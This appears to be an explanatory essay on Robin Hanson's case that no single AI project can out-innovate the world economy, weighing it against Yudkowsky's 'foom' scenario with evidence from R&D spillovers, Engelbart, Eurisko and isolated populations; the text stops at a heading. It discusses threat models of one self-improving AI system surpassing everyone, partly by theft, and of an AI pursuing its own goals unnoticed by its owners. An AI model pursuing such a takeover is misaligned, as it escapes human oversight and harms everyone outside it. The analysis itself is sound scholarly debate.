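# The argument that no single AI project can out-innovate the rest of the world economy

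## The claim and the debate it came from

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that no single AI project can out-innovate the rest of the world economy. He thinks innovation depends on many contributors who use one another's results, so an organisation that improves its own tools in private cannot keep pace with everyone outside it. He is arguing against a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends, in which one AI system learns to improve itself, keeps the gains and soon surpasses everyone else combined.

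Hanson posted the first version of *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) to a futurist mailing list on 9 September 1999 and revised it in September 2001. He and Yudkowsky debated the matter on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, between June and December 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The web forum LessWrong also lists a 2014 post by Hanson replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016).

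When the collected debate appeared, Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University who had spent nine years doing computer research, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which published the book. Their training shows in how they argue. Hanson relies on concepts from the study of economic growth, which he trusts because many researchers have applied them to many cases. Yudkowsky reasons from his own theory of how evolution, brains and machines search for good designs, and he doubts that we can learn much from farming or industry about a machine that rewrites itself.

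Hanson's 1999 essay argues that futurists expect too much of autarky, or self-sufficiency. He found this mistake in plans for space colonies, in tiny factories that would make anything from raw chemicals, and in what he called a "local singularity", where one small group's advances let it grow big enough to take over everything. Yudkowsky (1999) replied within days in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*. He thought a sudden takeover through a nanotechnology breakthrough would need at least a small country or a very large corporate lab. He did not expect a small lab to manage it unless AI had by then advanced to "semiautomated design". Their views were fairly close at that point, and the exception Yudkowsky made in passing resembles the case he defended in 2008. Hibbert (2000), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, thought the essay gave too little weight to Hanson's earlier point that people depend on one another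 for inventions as well as goods. The 2001 text bases its objection to a local singularity on that dependence.

### Terms

A *project* is one organisation that develops AI under single control, such as a company's lab, together with the AI systems it runs. An *innovation* is any new or better way of doing something, from a small fix to a famous invention. In economics, a *spillover* is the benefit an innovation brings to people who did not pay for it. For example, a lab receives a spillover when it reads a rival's published paper and uses it to train its next model more cheaply.

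*Recursive improvement* happens when people use better tools to build still better tools. On 12 November 2008, Hanson illustrated it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which picks a set of tools useful for improving one another and spends millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to itself and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

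An *automated researcher* is an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher with little or no help. It makes recursive improvement most direct, because the system that the project builds also does the building. A project with automated researchers might need very few people, whereas UberTool still needed a team to use its tools.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" is older than the debate. Yudkowsky credits it to the British statistician I. J. Good, who described a smart mind making itself smarter and using the gain to do so again. A *local intelligence explosion*, or "foom" in the slang of the debate, is a rapid, self-feeding rise in capability confined to one project, which starts small and ends stronger than everyone else. In a *global intelligence explosion*, the same kind of rise happens across many firms and countries that trade with and copy one another.

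*The Age of Em* describes the local version. A single AI system and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in AI software design and apply it to the system, which lets them quickly find several related innovations. Within days to months, the system outdoes the rest of the world, including other AIs, at some combination of innovating and stealing. The theft matters more to how dangerous such a system would be than to Hanson's claim about contributors, since a project that wins by stealing has not out-innovated the rest of the world.

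### What it means to out-innovate

"Out-innovate" can mean different things. The least demanding meaning is that a project makes faster progress than any one rival. The *field-wide reading* is that it makes faster progress in AI research than all other AI developers combined. The *economy-wide reading* is that it makes faster progress in useful technology generally than the rest of the world combined.

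A lab could out-innovate each of its rivals, all of them combined, or the rest of the economy, and achieving one of these does not imply achieving the next. Suppose a lab finds 15 useful improvements to its AI methods each month and each of its four rivals finds 8. The lab beats every rival, but the rivals find 32 between them, so if they share their results and few of the 32 are duplicates, the field as a whole moves faster than the lab. If the lab then automates much of its research and finds 60 a month, it out-innovates the field. But it still buys its chips from designers, manufacturers and toolmakers whose work its AI research does not replace, and it contributes almost nothing to batteries, crops or vaccines, so it has not out-innovated the rest of the economy.

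Hanson himself used chips as an example in the revised essay, observing that designing smaller chips keeps getting harder and that progress continues because a richer world can afford to spend more and more on the problem. By this reasoning, even a lab with the best AI methods in the world depends on growth that other people produce, much of it in industries unrelated to AI.

In the scenario Hanson rejects, an AI project first outpaces the other AI teams and then the rest of the world. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) describes an AI team that discovers a powerful insight into how thinking works and builds a system around it. That system then finds further insights more efficiently than all the other AI teams, even if those teams share their results. Each insight helps it find the next, until it is so good at thinking in general that after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the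 world put together. The second step needs its own argument, because someone could accept that one lab will pull ahead in AI research and still doubt that its lead would extend to everything else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats explosions in intelligence, technology and industry as separate steps.

A high level of technology is also different from a high rate of progress. Suppose the leading project scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 5 per cent a month, while the others score 80 and gain 6 per cent. The others are improving faster and draw level in about two years. If both sides gained 5 per cent, the leader would stay 25 per cent ahead indefinitely. So having the best model in the world does not show that a lab out-innovates anyone, because its lead may come from a head start.

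The growth rate matters so much because it can make up for almost any starting position. Hanson made this central to his November 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's case, which said that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. Yudkowsky preferred to state his thesis in other terms, but the arithmetic holds. A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity and doubles its own capacity every week would catch up in ten weeks. A world economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by less than 1 per cent in that time. Participants in the debate accept this calculation but disagree about whether one project could keep doubling that fast while the people and machines outside it could not.

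### What Hanson grants

Hanson takes the prospect of machine intelligence seriously. In November 2008 he listed many points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed, including that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. After the 2011 debate he wrote that "future superintelligences will exist". His earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first take only the few jobs where their advantage is strongest and eventually do most jobs. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2013, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually and from many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at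 all.

Hanson does not expect growth to stay at its present pace either. By the estimates in his revised essay, the world economy doubled about every two hundred thousand years before farming, every thousand years between farming and industry, and every fifteen years or so in the last century. He concluded from this record that another jump was quite possible, and in his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that it might be "just around the corner". Yudkowsky, arguing against him that same month, took him to be projecting an economy that doubles every month, which would be 180 times as fast as today. Someone who expects growth of that kind already accepts something close to a global intelligence explosion.

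Hanson (2013), in *Foom Debate, Again*, also accepted that AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor and could help them improve, but he doubted that it would be enough. By his count, dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, and overall growth has jumped suddenly and permanently only three times.

Hanson attacks the unevenness of the scenario, in which nearly all the gain goes to one small project. The motion debated at Jane Street expressed this unevenness well. It held that those who move first in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 at the end. Hanson himself thought the swing probably meant little,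 since contrarians usually win such debates.

In 2008 Hanson also put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. Both figures concern a "hand-coded" system, one that programmers write directly, and a change that nobody sees coming. Today's leading models learn from data, and the labs that build them are large and famous, so the 1 per cent figure is not Hanson's estimate for a lab of that kind.

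Hanson also thought it more likely that the first machine intelligences would be *emulations*, computer copies of particular human brains that could do those people's work, and he guessed that these were about two to six decades off. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which he thought probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. That seems fair for Hanson's overall picture of the future, but his argument about contributors applies just as well to software that people train.

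### Why the question is practical now

In December 2026 several labs run AI on their own research, and the leading ones have stronger models than they have released. Forecasts of where this leads have become common. A February post from the US think tank FAI, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each frontier lab would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them machines. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reported a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at the AI company Anthropic, that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, wrote that many people in the field now believe AI will soon automate most of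 the work of building better AI.

These forecasts are mostly about speed and don't settle Hanson's question. The think tank's prediction covers every frontier lab, which fits a global explosion at least as well as a local one. The kind of growth explosion Korinek warns of could also reach many firms and countries.

The difference matters for policy. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive improvement is near and whether to slow AI down in response. If one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, governments would have to watch the leader most closely, and a lead of a few months could be decisive. If gains spread as Hanson expects, the pace of the whole industry is the larger concern. Unreleased models make it harder to tell which is happening,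 because outsiders cannot use them or measure how much they speed up a lab's work.

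## Hanson's argument, premise by premise

Hanson made his argument piecemeal, in an essay, a run of blog posts and a few pages of a book. He came closest to stating the whole of it in his 2014 reply to Bostrom. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Being good at mental tasks in general takes thousands of separate good parts, so there is no one place to improve it.
2. Those parts come from a large community of people who build tools and use them.
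3. An AI project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources.
4. Whatever feedback speeds up research inside the project also speeds it up outside.
5. A project that keeps its results secret gives up revenue, along with the improvements other people would have made to its work.

Hanson concludes that one project cannot innovate faster than the rest of the world, and so cannot outgrow it. The premise about the community of builders comes from a November 2008 post, and the point about lost improvements goes back to the 1999 essay on autarky. The rest of the argument is in the 2014 reply. Hanson had read a few dozen reviews of Bostrom's book and found only two that mentioned his objection, and he ended the reply by asking what he was missing.

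### Thousands of parts

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He thinks people do such tasks by combining many specialised modules that evolution has refined, and that computers do them by combining modules that programmers have written over the past seventy years. A system that innovates well across a wide range of subjects would probably need thousands of good modules, and a much better innovator would need much better versions of nearly all of them. Bostrom seems to picture projects about as big as those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets. Hanson thinks improving so many modules would take far more innovation than a project of that size could produce.

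To explain the point, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, carries it to the town square and makes everyone bow down before it. We find this silly because we know that industry took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places. He thinks the idea of one project inventing a superintelligence is silly for the same reason.

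The analogy works only if intelligence is like industry, which is the point in dispute. An AI project can copy its software at almost no cost onto every computer it can afford, which a blacksmith could not do with his forge. But Hanson's premise is about inventing the software, which has to happen before anyone can copy it.

Hanson also drew on his years as an AI researcher, which ended about two decades before he wrote. In that time, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and he found that getting many details right mattered more. He believed that most progress in software followed progress in hardware, because good ideas usually had to wait until computers were cheap enough to run them.

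That experience predates the methods behind today's leading models. Developers now train one large network on an enormous body of text and other data, rather than writing thousands of modules by hand, and the network picks up many abilities in the process. A better training method can therefore improve many abilities at once, which is close to the single place for improvement that Hanson said did not exist. His 2001 essay suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass the Turing test by convincing someone in conversation that it is human. Today's chatbots are single systems with the breadth he thought would come late.

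Hanson seems to have been wrong about how the parts of an AI system would be put together, but right that it would take many people to supply them. Millions of people wrote the text these models train on, and many companies contributed to the chips and the training methods.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson used an imaginary company, UberTool, to test whether a small team could do without that community. His post, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, begins by explaining how tools improve one another. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tool A may aid B, which aids C, which aids D, which aids A. When such a loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, but a few caused the lasting jumps in world growth. UberTool's investors would be betting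 that the company had found another storm of this lasting kind and could keep it within the company.

Yudkowsky replied that such a company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. But if an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller effect.

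The next day Hanson offered a real example, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Engelbart's long 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. He defined the goal as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (reproduced in slides by Nielsen, 2015). He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation and electronic aids, rather than a few clever tricks for particular tasks.

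Engelbart then led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first computer mouse shown in public, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text now familiar from the web. Hanson thought it hard to imagine better conditions for a takeoff driven by tools, because Engelbart had seen before almost anyone else that computers would be unusually good at improving one another, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and had a team able to build them.

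Engelbart's team did not come close to displacing anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson observed that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few insights, and thought that even traveling through time to see a demo of modern software would not have helped him much. In his view, most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He then asked why, if UberTool's plan is not reasonable, anyone should take seriously the idea of a small team of AI minds that improves itself and takes over the world.

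Engelbart's project is only one case, and it is imperfect evidence. As Hanson acknowledged, Engelbart never set out to overtake the world. He also didn't try to keep his inventions to himself, and he ran out of money, so nobody knows what his team would have achieved with another twenty years. Still, an investor in 1968 could have made a very strong argument that each advance by the team would speed up the next, and the argument would have been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about similar arguments today.

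### Yudkowsky's answer on Engelbart

Yudkowsky answered on 26 November 2008 in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, which became chapter 24 of the debate book. He agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but for a different reason. The mouse made people more productive but not much better at inventing the next tool.

Yudkowsky had introduced the arithmetic a day earlier with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose running it on itself makes it 20 per cent faster. In the time this saves, it finds a few more improvements, which bring the total to 24 per cent, and the next round brings it to 24.8 per cent. Each round yields a fifth as much as the one before, so the total approaches 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25 per cent but never passes it. He calls the ratio between rounds *k*, by analogy with a nuclear chain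 reaction. The gains die out when *k* is below 1, but there is no such ceiling when it is 1 or more.

Hanson thought k for Engelbart's team was far below 1, for two reasons. The first was that computers helped with the easy part of the work. Cutting and pasting text beats retyping it, as Engelbart said, but most of the effort in writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which the computer didn't help with. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent.

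Yudkowsky's other reason is nearly the same as Hanson's. A small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just half a per cent. Even if that boost led to further boosts of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, the team would be working only about 1.7 times as fast as before, against an outside world with perhaps a thousand times as many brains. Yudkowsky compared such a company to one that adds a cherry to a cake other people have baked. He also pointed out that Engelbart did succeed in one sense, since the mouse came into use around the world. It spread slowly, and the gains went to everyone.

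Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree that Engelbart failed because too much of the work depended on human labour that his tools could not replace, and most of the people doing it worked elsewhere. Hanson applies this lesson to tools in general. Yudkowsky thinks it holds only while progress has to pass through "thousands and millions of engineers", and would not hold for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of their work.

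Yudkowsky seems to be right about the logic here. Engelbart's team shows that excellent tools are not enough when people still have to do the thinking, but his tools never did the thinking themselves, so his example isn't evidence about what happens when they do. In the labs that FAI expects, machines would make up most of the workforce and would do that thinking.

Yudkowsky himself raised a closer precedent. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for making revisions. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before, and Lenat also applied it to chip design. Yudkowsky thought its self-improvement loop was more closed than any before it. But Eurisko's progress stalled, even with Lenat stepping in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky's explanation was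 that it changed itself almost blindly and lacked the abstract understanding that people use when they search for ideas. Eurisko was far weaker than a human researcher, so it is poor evidence about automated researchers, but it does show that the ability to rewrite itself is not enough to keep a program improving if it is bad at research.

Hanson questioned whether being recursive makes AI special. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky's post of 25 November, he asked whether an office worker with modern computers is really only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to take as given, and that each of them makes it easier to improve everything else. He therefore saw no clear reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the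 architecture of a mind.

Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into making better tools matter here, and that most office work doesn't contribute to making them. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

Hanson asks a good question, because writing, science and programming languages have all helped people to invent more. His question also suggests that recursion is the wrong thing to argue about. A better programming language speeds up research at every company that adopts it, so the whole world speeds up together. An AI project would stand apart if its feedback loop ran mostly inside one organisation and others could not join it.

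### A technology that advances alone

Hanson had identified that requirement nine years earlier. In the "local singularity" passage of his autarky essay, he wrote that every version of the scenario assumes a very powerful but autonomous area of technology. By this he meant that progress in the area depends only on advances within it, which a small group can keep producing at will, and that great progress in that area alone is enough to let the group take over the world. He wrote that no technology so far had fitted this description.

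His discussion of nanotechnology shows why the second part is so demanding. Some futurists expected control over individual atoms to make nearly all goods cheap. Hanson noted that manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of the economy, and its physical equipment only about 5 per cent. He argued that nanotechnology by itself would make only that equipment cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating the whole process, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, and he thought this would take AI far beyond what existed.

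Hanson also suggests that futurists unconsciously picture future economies as being like our ancestors' small tribes, which made nearly everything they needed. This may explain why futurists would make such a mistake, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. His historical argument is stronger. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He adds that small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead.

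AI is probably a better candidate for such a technology than anything in the essay, because a system that can do research could in principle do it in other fields too. A project with a good enough system might be able to work on its own chips and factories when outside progress was too slow. But it would have to do the work in each field, and Hanson's two conditions help check whether it had done so.

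The last of the five premises concerns what a project loses by keeping its work secret. In 2014 Hanson granted that a project that isolates itself may stop others from building on its improvements. But it also forgoes the money it could have earned by selling them, which could have funded new projects and growth, and it loses customers who would have found uses and faults it missed.

This premise looks like the weakest of the five, because a company can read every published paper and buy the best chips on the market while publishing little of its own work. It can also earn money without revealing how its products work. Yudkowsky noted in his chapter on Engelbart that any firm that sells software but not its source code already does this. An AI lab can rent out one model and use a better one for its own research. It loses only what it could have earned from the better model and whatever outsiders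 would have done with it, and a lab with plenty of other income can bear that loss for a while.

### Which premises do the work

The first three premises make it unlikely that a project will start out ahead. A project with a thousandth of the world's research resources would have to get about a thousand times as much from each researcher and each computer as everyone else does, just to match them. If ability depends on thousands of parts from many makers, no single discovery is likely to bring a gain of that size.

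Even if these premises are true, the project could catch up later, depending on growth rates. Let *g* be the number of times the project's capability doubles each year, and *h* the number for the rest of the world. If the project starts at a thousandth of the world's capability, it needs about ten more doublings than the world to draw level, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. This takes about 10/(*g* − *h*) years. If the project's capability doubles three times a year and the world's doubles once, the project draws level in about five years, regardless of how many parts intelligence has or who invented them. If both double at the same rate, the project never draws level.

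So Hanson needs his fourth premise, that feedback works outside as well as inside, to exclude a later divergence. He put it as a conditional. *If* the feedback effects apply "nearly as strongly" to software outside the project as to software inside it, he wrote, the project gets little advantage from them. How much protection "nearly" gives depends on how fast everything is moving:

| Doublings per year, rest of the world | Doublings per year, project | Years until the project draws level |
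|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | never |
| 12 | 13.2 | about 8 |

A project that grows 10 per cent faster than everyone else needs a century to catch up if the world economy doubles every year, but only about eight years if it doubles every month. Hanson thinks growth might become that fast, and then even a small difference between the project's growth rate and everyone else's would soon matter.

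Hanson gave two reasons to expect the difference to be small. Bostrom had listed advantages that digital minds have over human ones, and Hanson replied that all software shares those advantages. He also said that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, and asked what would give one small project such an edge over it. These reasons show that outsiders can have the same kind of tool, but not that they will have the same tool at the same time. A project that keeps its best system to itself might be a year ahead in the quality of its researchers.

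Hanson found the opposite assumption implicit in one of Bostrom's graphs. The graph shows a system's ability rising past that of one person and then past that of all humanity combined. During this rise the system reaches the "crossover", after which its own actions drive most of its further improvement. Bostrom fixed the two lines for human ability at today's level, so they are flat. Hanson took the flat lines to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools meanwhile hardly improve. If the human lines rose too, the graph alone would no longer show that one project wins.

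### What Hanson has said since

In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson compares the local explosion to a comic-book super-villain plot and lists fifteen reasons against it. Among other things, he says that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture has mattered only modestly and proposals for new architectures have become rarer. He thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans won out mainly by sharing culture. He also argues that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

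Most of these reasons support the first two premises, about the many parts and their many makers. Only a couple bear on whether feedback would favour the project. One is that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware, which rivals can also buy. Another is that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work, so a smarter system would have no special advantage there. The evidence for the list is also thin. A reader complained that Hanson's flat assertions go well beyond the studies he cites, and Muehlhauser, who called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, "definitely" agreed.

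Another commenter on the same page, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right that there would be no foom but found parts of his reasoning weak. Hall expected AI to take off as aviation did after the Wright brothers' demonstration in Paris, when people saw that aeroplanes worked and the field attracted money and talent. This kind of growth is also a feedback loop, and it operates across the whole field.

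Hanson restated his position in 2023, after a poll of his Twitter followers in which they named foom as their main fear about AI. He wrote that very lumpy advances, meaning progress that comes in a few big jumps, are rare, as are technologies that improve a very broad range of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. He put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reports a similar figure from an interview, less than 1 per cent for a fast takeoff that ends the world.

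The scenario Hanson was judging in 2023 requires one lab to out-innovate everyone else. It also requires the AI to become an agent with its own plans, its goals to change radically as it grows, and its owners to miss all this despite heavy testing. Like his 2008 estimate, these figures are therefore not his odds of the first condition alone.

The argument from three rarities also depends on how independent the three properties are. If, for illustration, one technology in twenty has each property and the properties are independent, one in 8,000 has all three. But a big jump in the ability to do research would tend to be broad, since research is useful almost everywhere, and the project would have a strong motive to keep it secret. If a lumpy advance has an even chance of being broad, and a lumpy and broad one has an even chance of staying secret, the figure is one in 80. Such a technology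 is still unlikely, as Hanson concludes, but 100 times more likely than if the properties were independent.

Hanson conceded in 2023 that, in a sense, the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably resulted from a single underlying innovation. This is in tension with his first premise. But he argued that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that even then large parts of the existing world grew together. His case then depends less on the claim that no single innovation can matter so much, and more on the claim that the benefits of such an innovation will spread.

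*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to using past transitions in this way. It suggests that nobody should extrapolate economic trends past the explosion of a 100-megaton bomb without first having reason to think that the economy will continue afterwards. The objection is fair up to a point, because we cannot infer from three earlier transitions what a new kind of researcher will do. But those transitions still place some burden of proof on anyone who claims that this time the gains will stay in one place.

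Hanson's later interviews are about other subjects. Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson* presents him as seeing AI more as humanity's descendants than as its greatest threat. In The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacity that once made civilisations robust. The 2023 essay appears to be his latest full treatment of foom, and he wrote it before the leading labs had automated much of their own research.

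The scenario has since changed. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now think an overnight foom is plausible, because experiments take time. The guide instead describes several years of progress happening in one year, starting when AI is already close to human level at AI research. A lab that began with 10 million digital workers and made three years of progress in a year could run about 270 million by the end of that year.

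This version avoids some of Hanson's objections, since the lab is no longer tiny and does not need a single flash of insight. His point about feedback still applies. In the example, a lab's workforce triples with each year of progress. If one lab makes three years of progress while its rivals make one, its workforce grows 27-fold while theirs triple, so its size relative to theirs increases ninefold. If the rivals also make three years of progress, all the workforces grow 27-fold and the lab's relative lead does not change.

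## How much innovators depend on outsiders

Hanson's first two premises are that ability has thousands of parts and that a large community supplies them. Both are claims about innovation in general, so we can check them against fields other than AI. Economists have estimated how much firms and countries gain from research that others paid for, and anthropologists have studied groups that lost contact with everyone else.

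### Firms and countries

Another firm's research can help a company by giving it ideas, or hurt it by helping a competitor take its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) studied both effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, using data on 705 US firms from the early 1980s to 2001. To separate the effects, they measured how similar the firms' patents were and, separately, how similar their product lines were. They also used changes in US tax credits for research to check that the spillovers were causal. They estimated that an extra dollar of research brought the whole economy a return of about 55 per cent, while the firm that paid for it earned about 21 per cent.

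Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise on 1,985 firms with data up to 2015 and found a wider gap, 58 per cent against 14. They also estimated how much a firm's sales depend on other firms' research. For each firm, they added up the research that all the others had accumulated, giving more weight to firms with similar patents. With its workforce and equipment unchanged, a firm's sales rose by about 2.3 per cent when this pool grew by 10 per cent, but by only about 0.15 per cent when its own accumulated research grew by the same proportion.

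This is weaker support for Hanson than it looks, because the outside pool is so large. On average it is 94 times the size of the firm's own research, so a 10 per cent increase in the pool is more than nine times all the research the firm has. Dollar for dollar, the average firm's own research raises its sales about six times as much as research in the pool does. Firms seem to depend on outsiders mainly because there are so many of them. No firm in the sample could multiply its own research a hundredfold, so we can't use these estimates to predict what would happen to one that did.

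The estimates are also more reliable for sales than for share prices. When Lucking and colleagues used only the changes in research spending caused by tax credits, the estimated benefit of outside research to a firm's market value shrank by about two-thirds, while the benefit to its sales held up. Part of the apparent effect on share prices probably came from favorable conditions across a whole sector.

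Countries depend on outsiders too. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1994) treated foreign patents as a rough record of where ideas go, because patenting an invention abroad costs money and inventors do it only where they expect the patent to be worth something. They fitted a model of how inventions spread to data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies, and concluded that about half of US productivity growth came from foreign technology. For most countries, economists put the foreign share at 90 per cent or more.

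If the United States had lost all access to foreign technology, its own researchers would have had to contribute twice as much to keep growth at the same pace. A country that gets 90 per cent of its growth from abroad would need ten times as much from its own researchers. Increases this large are hard for a country, which has to educate its researchers first, but they are small compared with the workforce growth some forecasters expect inside AI labs. These figures also hold only if domestic research can replace foreign research, so that twice as many American researchers would have had the ideas that the Germans and Japanese had.

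Eaton and Kortum also found that US inventors earned 98 per cent of their revenue at home. An American inventor who kept an idea from foreigners would therefore have lost little income, which counts against Hanson's premise that secrecy is expensive.

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus used figures on productivity and profits between 1948 and 2001 to estimate that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to customers as lower prices. Customers can benefit from a cheaper light bulb without contributing to the next one, so this is weaker evidence for Hanson than it seems. The estimate measures how widely the benefits of innovation spread, not how much innovators need one another.

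Ideas do not reach everyone equally. Keller (2000), in *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, found that countries 10 per cent further from a major producer of technology, such as the United States, had about 0.15 per cent lower productivity. Between 1970 and 1995, the effect of distance weakened by a fifth, and foreign research became more important relative to domestic research. So countries were becoming more dependent on outsiders, at least in those years.

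### Isolated populations

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut some peoples off from one another for about ten thousand years. The economist Michael Kremer used this separation as a natural experiment in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He reasoned that everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so a larger population should have more ideas and advance faster.

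The groups began with broadly similar technology, and by 1500 their technology ranked in the order Kremer's theory predicts. The Old World of Africa, Asia and Europe, which had the most land and people, had ocean-going ships and guns. The Americas had farming and large cities, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had the simplest tools. Kremer also compared population densities, because before industrialization better technology mostly let more people live off the same land. The Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person and Australia a few hundredths. Estimates for Tasmania are too uncertain to rank its density above or below Australia's.

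Kremer's comparison covers only four land masses, and they differed in much besides population. The Old World had more plants and large animals that people could domesticate, as the geographer Jared Diamond later stressed. People had also lived there far longer, and much of Australia is desert. The comparison fits the idea that isolation slows a small group down, but it cannot show how much of the difference isolation caused.

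In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to argue the stronger claim that isolation can make a group lose skills. Archaeologists find bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in those from the last few thousand years. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people also lacked much of the fishing gear and warm clothing that mainland Australians had.

Henrich explained this with a model in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short of that person, by an amount α on average, but their results vary, and β measures how widely. With *N* learners, a few may do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

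β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α

If α is eight times β, a population of about 1,700 maintains its skill level. Skill improves in a larger population and gradually declines in a smaller one. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, growing from 10,000 learners to 100,000 helps only as much as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. Having more learners also helps only if their results vary. If every learner produced exactly the same result, β would be zero and skill would decline at any population size.

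Other researchers dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the food available to them, so their simple toolkit need not be a sign of loss. In 2016 the archaeologist Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence from traditional societies does not generally link larger populations to more complex tools.

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his account of how skills are lost hardly applies to an AI project. People learn crafts by watching and lose a little each time, whereas a project can store its methods as text and software and copy them exactly. In the model, this makes α, the loss in copying, close to zero, so even a small group never loses skill. It still advances more slowly than a large group, so an isolated project could fall behind even if it forgot nothing.

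### Small steps or large ones

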